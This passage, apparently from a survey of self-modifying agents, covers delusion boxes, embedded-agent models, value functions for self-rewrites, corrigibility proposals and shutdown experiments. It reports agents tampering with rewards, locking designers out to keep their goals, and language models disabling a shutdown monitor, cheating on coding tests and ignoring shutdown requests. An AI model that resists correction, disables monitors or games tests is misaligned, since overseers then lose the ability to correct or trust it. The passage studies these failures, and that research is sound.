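2. The agent still receives accurate information about the world alongside its altered reward, so using the box doesn't blind it.
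3. While the original program runs, an optimal agent sets the box to report a reward of 1.
4. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program was in place, which is also when the survival agent gets its utility. The two agents have the same goal.

The argument covers an optimal agent that knows its environment. Ring and Orseau extend it to learning and "real-world" agents by saying that similar behaviour is reasonable to expect. The argument also relies heavily on step 1. If there were a third program with different text that also set the box to 1, a survival agent replaced by it would lose all its utility, while a reward-seeking agent would lose none. A reward-seeking agent therefore has a reason to protect its stream of rewards, and protects its own code only if replacements are likely to interrupt that stream.

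The other agents face harder choices. A goal-seeking agent might first seek safety, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent has to replace its percepts to make them predictable, so it can't watch for danger while it uses the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to keep its code intact, but that doesn't guarantee that it learns anything, so its goal doesn't reduce to survival. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their arguments support only the narrower claim that such an agent would not deceive itself, and don't cover what it might do to the world in order to learn more.

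### Limits on time and memory

The 2011 agents run on an outside computer that finishes any calculation instantly. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring), published in 2012, the first model removes this assumption. The symbol π now stands for a program that must finish each step within a fixed number of computation steps and fit, together with its working memory, into a fixed number of bits. If it fails, the machine outputs default values. Given the last percept o, the program outputs a world action a and a next program π′, possibly at random. Its value after the history h is

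V(π, h) = Σ₍ₐ,π′₎ π(a, π′ | o) Σₑ ρ(e | ha) [ u(hae) + γ V(π′, hae) ]

The first sum averages over what the program might output and the second over how the environment might respond. The belief ρ doesn't depend on π or π′, because this environment has no access to the code. Orseau and Ring define the optimal agent as the program with the highest value before anything has happened. Finding this program is uncomputable, but the program itself, unlike AIXI, is computable.

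The program receives only the last percept as input, so it must write any information it needs to keep into the next program, π′. A Q-learner in this model therefore modifies itself at every step, because it has to store its updated table in π′. In Everitt and colleagues' framework, the same Q-learner never modifies itself, because memory belongs to the history rather than to the program.

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), a companion paper, keeps the agent's code fixed but lets the environment alter the agent's memory. It shows that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose the environment wipes the agent's memory before every step and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. A deterministic program is in the same situation each time, so it repeats the same action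 and is never rewarded. A program that chooses between two actions by flipping a coin is rewarded about half of the time. With an intact memory, a deterministic agent could alternate between the two actions.

### Code and memory inside the environment

Orseau and Ring's space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can read and change both. An outside computer still runs the code instantly, and the definition leaves out the limits on time and memory at first. At each step the program π writes a candidate π′, and the environment then leaves some π″ in its place. Orseau and Ring first write the model with separate actions and percepts, as in the 2011 paper, and then notice that they don't need them. The environment can write any observation directly into π″, and the agent can write any action into π′. This leaves

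V(π, h) = Σ_π′ π(π′) Σ_π″ ρ(π″ | hπ′) [ u(hπ′π″) + γ V(π″, hπ′π″) ]

where h is the record of everything that has appeared in the agent's memory, up to and including π. In this equation π plays two parts. As an entry in the record, it is a string of bits, and in the expression π(π′) it is the function that the outside computer evaluates by running those bits.

Such an agent can at least represent facts about its own code, for example that its designers will probably install a more efficient version next year. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI cannot make such a prediction even in principle, and neither can the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it has proved the rewrite useful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI cannot represent another agent running AIXI, for the same reason that it cannot represent itself.

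Embedding also rules out a kind of universal optimality. Orseau and Ring point out that, for any program, there is an environment that always gives that program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

Something similar holds without embedding, since one environment can punish a first action forever and another can punish its alternative. But without embedding, two agents that act identically always receive the same percepts, whereas an embedded agent can lose all its reward because of a comment in its source file, while a competitor that takes the same actions receives full reward.

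This environment needs to read the agent's text, and a programmer can build it just by comparing the agent's file with a stored string. The corresponding extended environment, which gives a reward of 0 to every program that computes a certain policy and 1 to all others, is not computable in Alexander and colleagues' sense. If the policy is "always work", computing this environment would require recognising every program that always works. The earlier example of a program that idles once a machine M has stopped shows that no algorithm can do this.

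### A world that computes the agent

The space-embedded agent still has an outside computer, which may do more work than the whole environment could. Orseau and Ring's final step is to let the environment run the agent. In the equation above, they replace π(π′), the probability that the program writes π′, with a probability that ρ assigns to the same event. The agent's computation and the environment's response are then both steps of one process, and the two sums merge into one:

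V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [ u(π₁…πₜ) + γ V(π₁…πₜ) ]

π\* = the π₁ of at most l bits that has the highest V(π₁)

Each part has a different meaning from the one it had in the standard model:

- π₁ is the text that the programmers put into the world at the start.
- πₜ, for later steps, is whatever the world's state contains at that time in the region that the utility function looks at. Orseau and Ring call it a "window" onto the environment. It need not contain a program.
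- ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) is the probability of the window's next contents, given everything seen in it so far. It covers the agent's thinking, its actions and the world's reactions.
- u(π₁…πₜ) scores the sequence of contents. Nothing requires π₁ to contain a copy of u.
- V on the right-hand side is the value of carrying on from there, discounted by γ.

The length limit l applies only to π₁ and leaves finitely many candidates. Without it, there might be no best initial program, because a longer program can always hold more prepared responses to worlds the programmers can't yet tell apart. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. Later contents need no limit because the world determines how much memory the agent can acquire. The limit on computing time disappears for the same reason.

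They illustrate the model with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule, such as Conway's Game of Life. The programmers set a small square of cells, and utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives somewhere, even if it drifts away from its original cells. Small moving patterns called gliders arrive from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, which may require detecting and dodging gliders. The utility function could also count all the live cells in the world, making the window the entire world.

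The equation does not include a choice of action. In the work-and-idle world with the 10% fault, starting with W still has a value of about 4.2, provided that the window also shows whether the work was done. But the calculation doesn't treat W as a policy; it uses only the fact that worlds with this text in the window tend to produce "done". The only maximisation is over π₁, and the programmers perform it, at least on paper. Orseau and Ring accept this and note that the programmers, too, are part of the environment. A question such as "would the agent agree to this rewrite?" can't be translated directly into the model, because somebody would first have to say which part of the world's computation counts as agreeing.

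Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, agree that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring themselves call it a possible step backward for narrow AI, since the interaction between agent and world is no longer visible, and say that we know far too little about ρ. Their 2012 paper defines an ideal but proves almost nothing about how it would behave.

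### A game that an agent can win only by rewriting itself

A game set in Botworld illustrates the drawback of separating the agent from its environment. Botworld is a simulated grid whose robots carry small computers with numbered registers that hold programs and data. The player programs a robot called Rob, who has cargo worth $1. A second robot, Omega, has cargo worth $100 and will trade if it can be sure that Rob will drop his cargo at the third step. Omega can't simulate Rob's program, so it inspects Rob's first eight registers and trades only if they contain a specific, very simple program that drops the cargo.

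The game lasts five steps, and only goods in the left square count at the end. To win, Rob must go to Omega's square on the right, overwrite his own registers with the required program, let that program drop the cargo, pick up Omega's, and return. A short hand-written program does this.

AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most t steps, cannot change its own program. If Rob runs AIXItl, AIXItl's actions go to one output register, while the other registers hold AIXItl itself. Its outputs never change those registers, so Omega never sees what it requires, however often they repeat the game. This follows from how the game connects AIXItl to the robot.

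Omega's demands are artificial, but a similar problem arises in a variant where Omega doesn't inspect code. Rob can cooperate for a payoff of 2 or exploit Omega for 3, but working out how to exploit Omega takes a long computation that heats up his hardware. Omega detects the heat and defects, which leaves both with 1. Rob therefore does best by cooperating without thinking hard. AIXItl can't do this because it runs through an enormous number of programs before every action, which always heats up its hardware and leads Omega to defect.

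The obvious remedy is to connect AIXItl's output to its program registers. One critic of the argument expects the resulting agent to do very badly, but blames its lack of prior knowledge rather than the split between agent and environment. AIXItl starts with no information about how self-modification works, so the first program it installs will almost certainly be useless, and a useless program can't learn from the mistake. Any agent without detailed prior knowledge has this problem. On this view, the hand-written program does better because its author knew the rules.

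Another reply describes a way to give AIXItl time to learn. A wrapper passes the robot's registers to AIXItl as a percept and treats AIXItl's output as a program. The wrapper backs up AIXItl, runs the new program, and then restores the backup. If the programs are written in a language where every program finishes, a bad one wastes only one round. AIXItl could then learn what Omega wants by trial and error, while the machine that runs it rewrites its own code.

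Both replies are right about this game. Whether AIXItl can win depends on which registers its output reaches, and a designer can change that. But the wrapper works by keeping the real AIXItl out of reach, and AIXItl still has no reason to protect the backup. Its value equation assumes that every future action will be the best one available. AIXItl can learn that its actions stop having any effect after a certain event. But its equation has no term, like the c in the fully modifiable agent's equation, for a different program choosing those actions, and prior knowledge alone doesn't supply one.

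### Testing a rewrite on a copy

*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) turns these ideas into environments in which ordinary learning algorithms can run. An agent consists of a "brain", a set of actions and a set of sensors. At each step, the brain receives a reward and some percepts, and returns an action and a new brain. A transition function then updates the world, and may also change, add or remove agents. As with Ring and Orseau's fully modifiable agent, the agent proposes its next version, but the environment determines what that version actually is.

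The definition has a gap, which Miles partly acknowledges. A sensor is a function that can take agents as inputs, and agents contain sensors. Miles gives the example of two agents, each with a single sensor that returns the output of the other agent's sensor, so neither output is defined. Cantor's argument also rules out admitting all possible sensors.

One of Miles's test environments adapts the whisky problem from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent walks towards a goal through a grid in which one square contains whisky. Stepping on that square raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so that nine out of ten of its moves are random. In Miles's version, the effect is permanent, and a Q-learner can learn that whisky is bad for it only after drinking it.

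Miles's algorithm, just-copy-it, tests unfamiliar modifications more safely. It creates a copy of itself that can't make further copies, lets the copy take the modification, and tracks the copy's rewards for a fixed period. It then deletes the copy, and it takes the modification itself only if the copy did better than the original had. Over 20,000 steps it earned far more reward than plain Q-learning, although in one run a drunken copy did well by luck, so the original drank too.

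Whether plain Q-learning coped depended on the kind of damage. When Miles added coffee, which resets the exploration rate to 0.05, Q-learning learned to drink it and avoid the whisky afterwards, because its table of estimates had survived. Q-learning failed when Miles added soap, which erases the table, while just-copy-it learned to avoid the soap by watching its copy.

This is one answer to the critic of the Botworld argument, since the agent learns about self-modification without risking its own program. It works only if the agent can copy itself and recognise which actions will modify it, and if the trial lasts long enough to be informative. Just-copy-it consistently turned down a camera that would have let it see further, because the copy had too much to learn from the new images in the time it had.

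## Choosing how to value a rewrite

Just-copy-it determines a rewrite's value by observing a copy. An agent that can predict a rewrite's effects can calculate that value in advance, but its designer must first decide which policy the agent assumes will act later, its present one or the one it is about to install. The designer must also decide whether the present utility function or the next one scores the result. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that make these choices differently, and prove that only one of them makes the ability to self-modify harmless.

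### Three value functions

Let π be the agent's present policy and u its present utility function. Suppose that the action a, besides doing something in the world, installs a policy π′ and a utility function u′. In all three cases, V(π, h) is the value of the action that π picks after the history h. The value of an action is one of these:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u′(hae) + γ V(π, hae) ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ V(π, hae) ]

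Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ V(π′, hae) ]

The ignorant and realistic equations keep u fixed throughout the recursion, so they evaluate even the distant future with the agent's current utility function. The hedonistic equation evaluates each step with the utility function the agent has just installed.

When an action specifies only the next policy, the utility function never changes, so the hedonistic and ignorant equations are the same. They differ when the action specifies the next utility function, u′. For an ignorant or realistic agent, u′ only identifies the next policy π′, which is optimal for u′, but for a hedonistic agent it also changes the score.

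In the work-and-idle world, with a discount factor of 0.9, the three equations give these values:

| Choice | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: always work and keep W | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| S: work and install I | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Always idle and set the utility function to 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

W earns an expected 0.8 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its value is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Every way of valuing a rewrite gives this result because W installs itself and does not change the utility function.

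The ignorant equation assumes that S will choose every later action. S works after every history, so this equation also gives 8. In the realistic equation, I chooses every action from the second step on. I never works, so the value is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8.

In the last row, the new utility function always returns 1 and applies from the step in which the agent installs it, so the hedonistic value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that idles forever gets 0 under the original utility function.

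The realistic column also shows each choice's actual value by the original standard. Everitt and colleagues measure performance this way, so, as they admit, the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological".

An ignorant agent maximises a value function that leaves out the consequences of self-modification. It may still have an accurate model of how it can rewrite itself.

### Why hedonistic and ignorant agents go wrong

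Theorem 14 generalises the bottom row of the table. A policy that always installs the constant utility function 1 has the maximum hedonistic value after every history, whatever it does in the world. This is because no step can score more than 1, so no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that limit.

Working while installing the constant function is also worth 10, so a hedonistic agent has no reason to prefer either working or idling. The chess agent that resets its own utility function is in the same position. Everitt and colleagues think that such an agent might, at worst, care only about surviving to enjoy its score, or it might not mind whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome. They add that the theorem still holds if the hedonistic equation uses the future policy instead of the present one, so predicting the successor's behaviour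 doesn't help an agent that scores outcomes with the successor's utility function.

Two policies that take the same world actions but install different successors after some history have the same ignorant value, provided that no policy's behaviour depends on the record of past installations (Theorem 15). As W and S show, control never passes to the successor in the ignorant equation, so the successor cannot affect the total.

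An ignorant agent values all possible successors equally and breaks ties arbitrarily, so it may install I and never work again. Its first world action is still the right one, because the error concerns only what comes afterwards.

### Why realistic agents are safe

By Theorem 16, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy π₁ makes only harmless changes. At every later step, the current policy's action is as good, by the original utility function, as the one π₁ would have taken. The theorem requires π₁ to have a name, so that the agent can keep it, and the belief and utility function to be modification-independent.

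The proof is by induction:

1. The best achievable value after a history depends only on its world actions and percepts, because a policy that ignores the record of installed names can achieve it. This uses the appendix result about adding the name p\*.
2. At the first step, π₁ is in charge and takes a best action, by assumption.
3. Suppose that the policy in charge at some later step also takes a best action, and that this action installs π′. Suppose further that, after some possible percept e, π′ would do worse than π₁.
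4. The agent could have taken the same world action and installed π₁ instead. That would have been at least as good after every percept and strictly better after e, so its expected value would have been higher.
5. This contradicts step 3, where the action was a best one. So π′ takes a best action after every possible percept, and the argument repeats.

An agent that starts with W can therefore replace it with the program that checks whether n² + n is even, or alternate forever between two names for working. It will not install I. It also will not install S, even though S would work at the next step, because S would also install I in the same action.

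A realistic chess agent likewise leaves its utility function alone, since a successor that rates every position as perfect would win fewer games. But the theorem rules out changes only to the utility function, not to the percepts it scores. If the function returns the reward, the agent may still tamper with the program that computes the reward, much as it might use a delusion box.

### What the theorem takes for granted

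The requirement that π₁ have a name is easy to overlook. Suppose again that only I and S have names. The best initial policy is then unnamed. It always works and installs S, for a value of 1.52. At the second step S runs, and it works and installs I, for a value of 0.8, where the initial policy would have installed S again, for 1.52. Optimal planning at the start therefore leads to a successor that chooses worse than the initial policy would have.

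The theorem also covers only histories in which the agent chose every action, though it allows for any sequence of percepts. Let W′ be a policy that works and reinstalls itself until the history contains an "idle", and then idles forever. W′ is worth 8, so a realistic agent may replace W with it. If a faulty motor then makes the agent idle once, the agent will never work again, whereas under W it would have gone back to work.

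Optimality is also a strong assumption. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), discussed in the next section, uses the same model but assumes near-optimality instead.

Modification-independence hides several assumptions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate three of them, writing in terms of a stored reward function rather than a general utility function:

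- The stored function has no direct effect on the world. If other agents can read it, the agent may gain by changing it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The stored function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might change it just to see how the user reacts and learn something from that.
- The rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in place.

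The Simpleton Gambit violates the first assumption because the environment rewards the agent for the program it installs. Orseau and Ring's survival agent violates the third because its utility depends on the text of its code.

Finally, the agent must know what its rewrites do. In the model, it knows which policy each name stands for. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that this earlier theory is of little help when an agent modifies itself through ordinary actions whose effects it doesn't yet know. For this reason, the agent in its test environment modifies itself by drinking whisky rather than by choosing from a list of policies. Everitt and colleagues also call learning about such effects an important next step.

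### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard had proved a similar statement four years earlier. His Proposition 4 concerns an agent whose policy π\* picks the best available pair of an action and a next policy. It assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent breaks ties by changing its policy only for a strict gain. Under these assumptions, π\* always chooses itself as the next policy.

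Suppose it didn't. By the rule, the new policy would have to be strictly better than π\*, and so strictly better after at least one possible observation. The utility of the history up to that point is the same for both policies, so the new policy's next choice would be better than that of π\*. But π\* always makes the best available choice, so this is a contradiction.

Hibbard's statement depends largely on the tie rule. An ignorant agent that follows this rule won't switch from W to S either, because 8 is not strictly more than 8. Everitt and colleagues therefore observe that the statement holds for ignorant agents as well, so it can't distinguish a sound value function from an unsound one. It shows that some optimal policy leaves itself in place, whereas Theorem 16 shows that every optimal policy is safe for a realistic agent, however it breaks ties. The stronger result matters to a designer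 who has specified the value function but can't control which optimal policy the agent ends up with.

The rule also has a practical drawback. If Π is a set of programs and computation takes no time in the model, a faster program with the same behaviour offers no strict gain, so the agent rejects it. A realistic agent without the rule could adopt the faster program.

Hibbard also considers whether an agent would refuse to improve its beliefs. A forward-looking calculation doesn't help the agent decide, because it would evaluate the new belief using the present one. He answers that agents should learn better beliefs by looking back at their history, which the standard framework already lets them do.

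### The price of keeping one's values

A realistic agent protects whatever utility function it starts with, including a wrong one. Suppose the designers in the work-and-idle world discover that the work does harm. After the next step, they will replace the utility function with one that makes the agent idle forever, unless the agent idles for that step to lock them out. Under its current utility function, working and accepting the change is worth 0.8, while locking them out is worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

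The agent therefore resists. The figure of 7.2 is the same as for shielding its memory from a fault, because the calculation uses only probabilities and utilities, which don't distinguish a technician from a failing chip. An ignorant agent assumes that it will go on working in either case, so it would compare 7.2 with 8 and would not resist the designers.

Everitt and colleagues mention two further drawbacks. The first arises if designers want an agent to learn its values by revising a provisional utility function as evidence comes in. A realistic agent judges the revisions by the provisional function, so it has a reason to install a successor that stops revising.

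The second drawback is that a realistic agent can prefer to stop exploring. Suppose it picks one of its two actions at random in a tenth of its steps. It then works 95% of the time and expects 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. It believes a successor that never explores is worth 8, so it prefers that successor. If the belief is wrong, and idling has some benefit the agent hasn't yet found, the successor won't find it either.

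An agent can also become hard to correct without defending a particular goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes rewrites that keep performance high in the short run but weaken later feedback. For instance, if an agent keeps enlarging the set of hypotheses it can represent, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise to new cases.

### Making use of ignorance

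One way to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, is to deliberately use the ignorant value function. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing rocks, diamonds, a user and two switches. The agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user changes the function to reward diamonds. The agent can also change the function directly with the switches.

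An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises whatever reward it will receive, so it sets both switches to give reward and collects rocks and diamonds. A realistic agent avoids both the user and the switches, and collects rocks. An agent that plans with its current reward function but ignores future changes to it has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past them and ends up collecting diamonds, as intended. The choice between the last two depends on whether it matters more that the agent guards its reward function against accidents or that it lets the user change it.

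Learning algorithms differ in a similar way. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies environments in which something, such as a supervisor, a safety filter or physical damage, may alter an action between the agent's choice and its execution. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing altered the actions. It therefore learns neither to evade a supervisor nor to avoid damaging itself. In the whisky environment, where the whisky is worth 5 and the gold 50, it values drinking as if it would then walk straight to the gold.

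Evolution strategies search directly for the policy with the highest total reward and take every alteration into account. This search can favour policies that hide from the supervisor or merely look interpretable to an overseer.

Langlois and Everitt show that whether Sarsa takes alterations to its actions into account depends on which next action it uses to update its estimates. One version uses the action its policy chose and ignores alterations, just as Q-learning does. Another uses the action actually executed and takes them into account. A programmer could switch between them by changing a single variable, perhaps without realising that it affects how the agent responds to being overruled. The distinction is therefore not quite the one drawn in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, between algorithms that learn about the policy they actually follow, such as Sarsa, and those that learn about the best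 policy they could follow, such as Q-learning.

### Changing the goal instead

A realistic agent will also accept correction if its utility function gives it a reason to. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. A correction then changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent goes to the user first to find out what to collect.

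How well this works depends on how accurately the designer describes the relationship between corrections and the truth. An agent that wrongly considers a correction uninformative will ignore it, and one that values evidence too highly might force the user to answer its questions.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent designed to accept correction through a proper channel but still have an incentive to protect its reward function from accidental drift.

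*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method for turning nearly any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates. At every step, the agent may reject updates without penalty. Its new reward for an action is the value the action would have under the original goal if the agent rejected updates, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, so the new discount factor is 0.

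In the example with the designers, the transformed rewards are:

| Action | Reject updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 8 + δ |
| Idle to lock the designers out | 7.2 | 7.2 + δ |

The agent works and accepts the update. Locking the designers out now wastes a step, since the agent can reject updates without penalty, and the bonus makes accepting better than rejecting. Hudson proves that, until someone requests an update, the transformed agent achieves the original goal as well as before. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to having a particular goal, and that agents who take the same action cause the same outcomes whatever their goals. Both assumptions are closely related to modification-independence.

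The recipe doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when doing so doesn't reduce its utility. Its extension to successors penalises actions that create agents without the same property, but this requires a known list of those actions.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using only prompts. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and Hudson told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, so the change reduced their resistance to shutdown but didn't improve the underlying goal.

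Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can make an agent fully corrigible across a class of environments where some catastrophes earn positive reward and the agent can shut itself down or rewrite its rewards. The theorem assumes a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't contradict Hudson's result.

Nayebi's alternative combines five utility functions, which cover deference, keeping the off-switch usable, honesty, low impact and the task itself. Its weights make the safety terms dominate the task. The guarantee of corrigibility applies only to the agent as designed. If an adversary can modify the agent arbitrarily, no algorithm can decide in general whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

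Another proposal, by Elliott Thornley, is to train agents that have no preference between histories of different lengths, so that they have nothing to gain from avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents can give up large rewards. In his example, an agent can collect coins for two steps, or press a button and continue for five. An ordinary learner presses the button, while Thornley's agent chooses between the two lengths at random. Putting more coins within reach of the longer history can make the loss arbitrarily large.

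### How likely resistance is

Thorstad also doubts that theorems about shutdown show that agents are likely to resist it. A request to shut down is evidence that something is going wrong, so an agent that cares about human preferences would often want to comply. This is compatible with Theorem 16, which predicts resistance only to changes that lower expected utility by the agent's present standard. But the argument assumes that the present standard already gives enough weight to what people want, and the difficult case is when the designers got that part wrong.

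Theory alone doesn't settle which kind of agent will result from training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says the formal results on self-modification depend on their assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) compares the argument that trained agents will guard their goals with Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference makes corrigibility self-correcting, and finds no result that decides between them.

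The experiments mostly concern shutdown, which is simpler than a change of goal. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which the models o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept solving problems past an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining to three leading models how to comply eliminated the resistance.

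In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of agents at work and gave the models a tool for checking who sent each request. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of responses on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% on real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on one of the benchmarks. On that benchmark, Claude Fable 5 always complied when it had the tool but failed to comply in 23% of trials without it.

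Without the tool, models also had trouble telling a real operator from an impostor. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests to stop, also obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones planted in the files it was reading. By contrast, the theory's realistic agent resists both the technician and the fault.

When the models gave a reason for refusing, it was often doubt that the request was genuine or a wish to finish the task. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish a model's motivation. A wish to finish the task would fit the realistic value function, but so would a habit of completing whatever is in progress, without any calculation about successors.

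## Testing value preservation when the agent makes mistakes

By Theorem 16, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless rewrites. No real agent is optimal, so it matters whether a nearly optimal agent makes nearly harmless rewrites. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak examine this in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They keep Everitt and colleagues' model, including its policy names and modification-independence, and weaken only the assumption of perfect rationality.

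### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek and colleagues measure the agent's loss at step t, which is the best value achievable from that step on minus the value the agent will actually get. They judge both by the correct utility function, belief and discount factor, and they don't discount the result back to the first step. They separate four kinds of agent:

- An ε-optimiser has correct knowledge, but the action it picks can be worth up to ε less than the best one.
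- An ε-misaligned agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function can be off by up to ε after any history.
- An ε-ignorant agent also optimises perfectly, but the probability it gives to any set of next percepts can be off by up to ε.
- An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ\*.

The examples below use γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, so an agent can lose at most 10, except for the impatient agent, for which γ\* is 0.95 and the maximum loss is 20.

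| Imperfection | Worst-case loss at step t | Example | Grows with rewriting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at first, 10 from step 67 | yes |
| Utility function | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 | no |
| Belief | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 | no |
| Discount factor | about (2γ\*^k − 1)/(1−γ\*), where γ^k = 1/2 | 8.5 | no |

The last three errors stay limited because the agent still optimises perfectly. Theorem 16 still applies, with the wrong utility function, belief or discount factor replacing the right one. Every successor is therefore optimal by the same slightly wrong standard, so the worst case is no worse for later versions than for the first.

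If the agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, its estimate of a policy's value is off by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The agent can underrate the best policy by 0.1 and overrate another by 0.1, so it can choose a policy whose value is up to 0.2 below the best.

A wrong belief costs more because errors accumulate within a forecast. If each prediction is off by 0.01, the probability of an event ten steps ahead can be off by 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 0.1. Discounting limits the total. (The sum in the proof actually comes to 1/γ times the printed bound, or 1.83.)

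Roughly the first 6.6 steps carry half of the total weight with γ = 0.9, but only 29% with γ\* = 0.95. An impatient agent may therefore choose full utility for about 6.6 steps and nothing afterwards over nothing at first and full utility from then on. Measured with γ\*, it loses about 8.5 in discounted utility by doing so.

### How a small error grows

When an agent optimises imperfectly, the value it can lose grows over time. A loss of δ at step t reduces the value at the first step by only γ^(t−1) × δ, so an agent that may fall short by ε at the first step can lose up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. If ε is 0, this limit is also 0, as in Theorem 16.

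Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies that comes close to the limit. In the work-and-idle world, it looks like this. The policies are C1, C2, C3 and so on, and each installs the next. The first 64 work, and all later ones idle. Seen from the start, the idling costs 0.9⁶⁴ × 8 = 0.0094, so C1 is within 0.01 of the best policy. As the agent moves along the chain, the loss grows:

| Rewrites so far | Upper limit on the loss | Loss in the chain | Limit for a fixed policy |
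|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0094 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.0105 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 0.010 |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 0.010 |

Each rewrite in this chain brings the idling one step closer and multiplies the loss by 1/0.9, so no single rewrite does much damage.

The last column needs a stronger assumption than the one in the paper. Theorem 14 gives this limit for any fixed agent that is within ε of the best at the start. But a fixed policy that works for 64 steps and then idles also meets that condition, and it eventually loses everything without any rewrite. The comparison holds if we require the initial policy to be within ε of the best after every history, because a fixed policy then never loses more than ε. C1 still qualifies, because 64 steps of work follow whenever it is the current policy. The loss comes from the later policies, which the requirement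 doesn't cover.

If every successor had to meet the same standard on its own, the loss would never exceed 0.01, and C2 would already fail. Acceptance tests for rewrites can enforce this standard.

Heavier discounting speeds up the deterioration. With γ = 0.5, the limit reaches its maximum of 2 after eight rewrites, whereas with γ = 0.99 it is still below 0.017 after fifty. The agent has lost almost nothing by its own discounted standard, but Tětek and colleagues argue that designers often introduce discounting only to make planning tractable, and care about the distant future more than the discount factor implies.

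The limit also applies only on average. Suppose a warning light comes on after the first step with probability 0.001, and the agent installs a successor that idles forever if it sees the light and works otherwise. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.9 × 8 = 0.0072, which is within the tolerance, even though this single rewrite makes the agent lose all future value if the light comes on.

Tětek and colleagues call the deterioration a gradual misalignment, but nothing in their model rewrites the utility function. The later policies achieve less utility as measured by the original function, and an observer could equally well describe them as incompetent or as pursuing another goal. The figures are also worst cases. Random errors might partly cancel, and the model includes no human who could correct the agent.

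All these bounds concern policies as functions, since the proofs don't use the programs behind the names. However, the assumption that a fixed agent stays within ε after every history is about how the agent is built. It is plausible for an agent that runs the same search with the same accuracy before every action, but a successor may have lost part of that search.

### Rewrites that damage learning

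In those results, the size of a knowledge error is given in advance. A real agent has to reduce its errors by learning, and a rewrite can damage its ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this problem for agents that learn to predict labels from examples.

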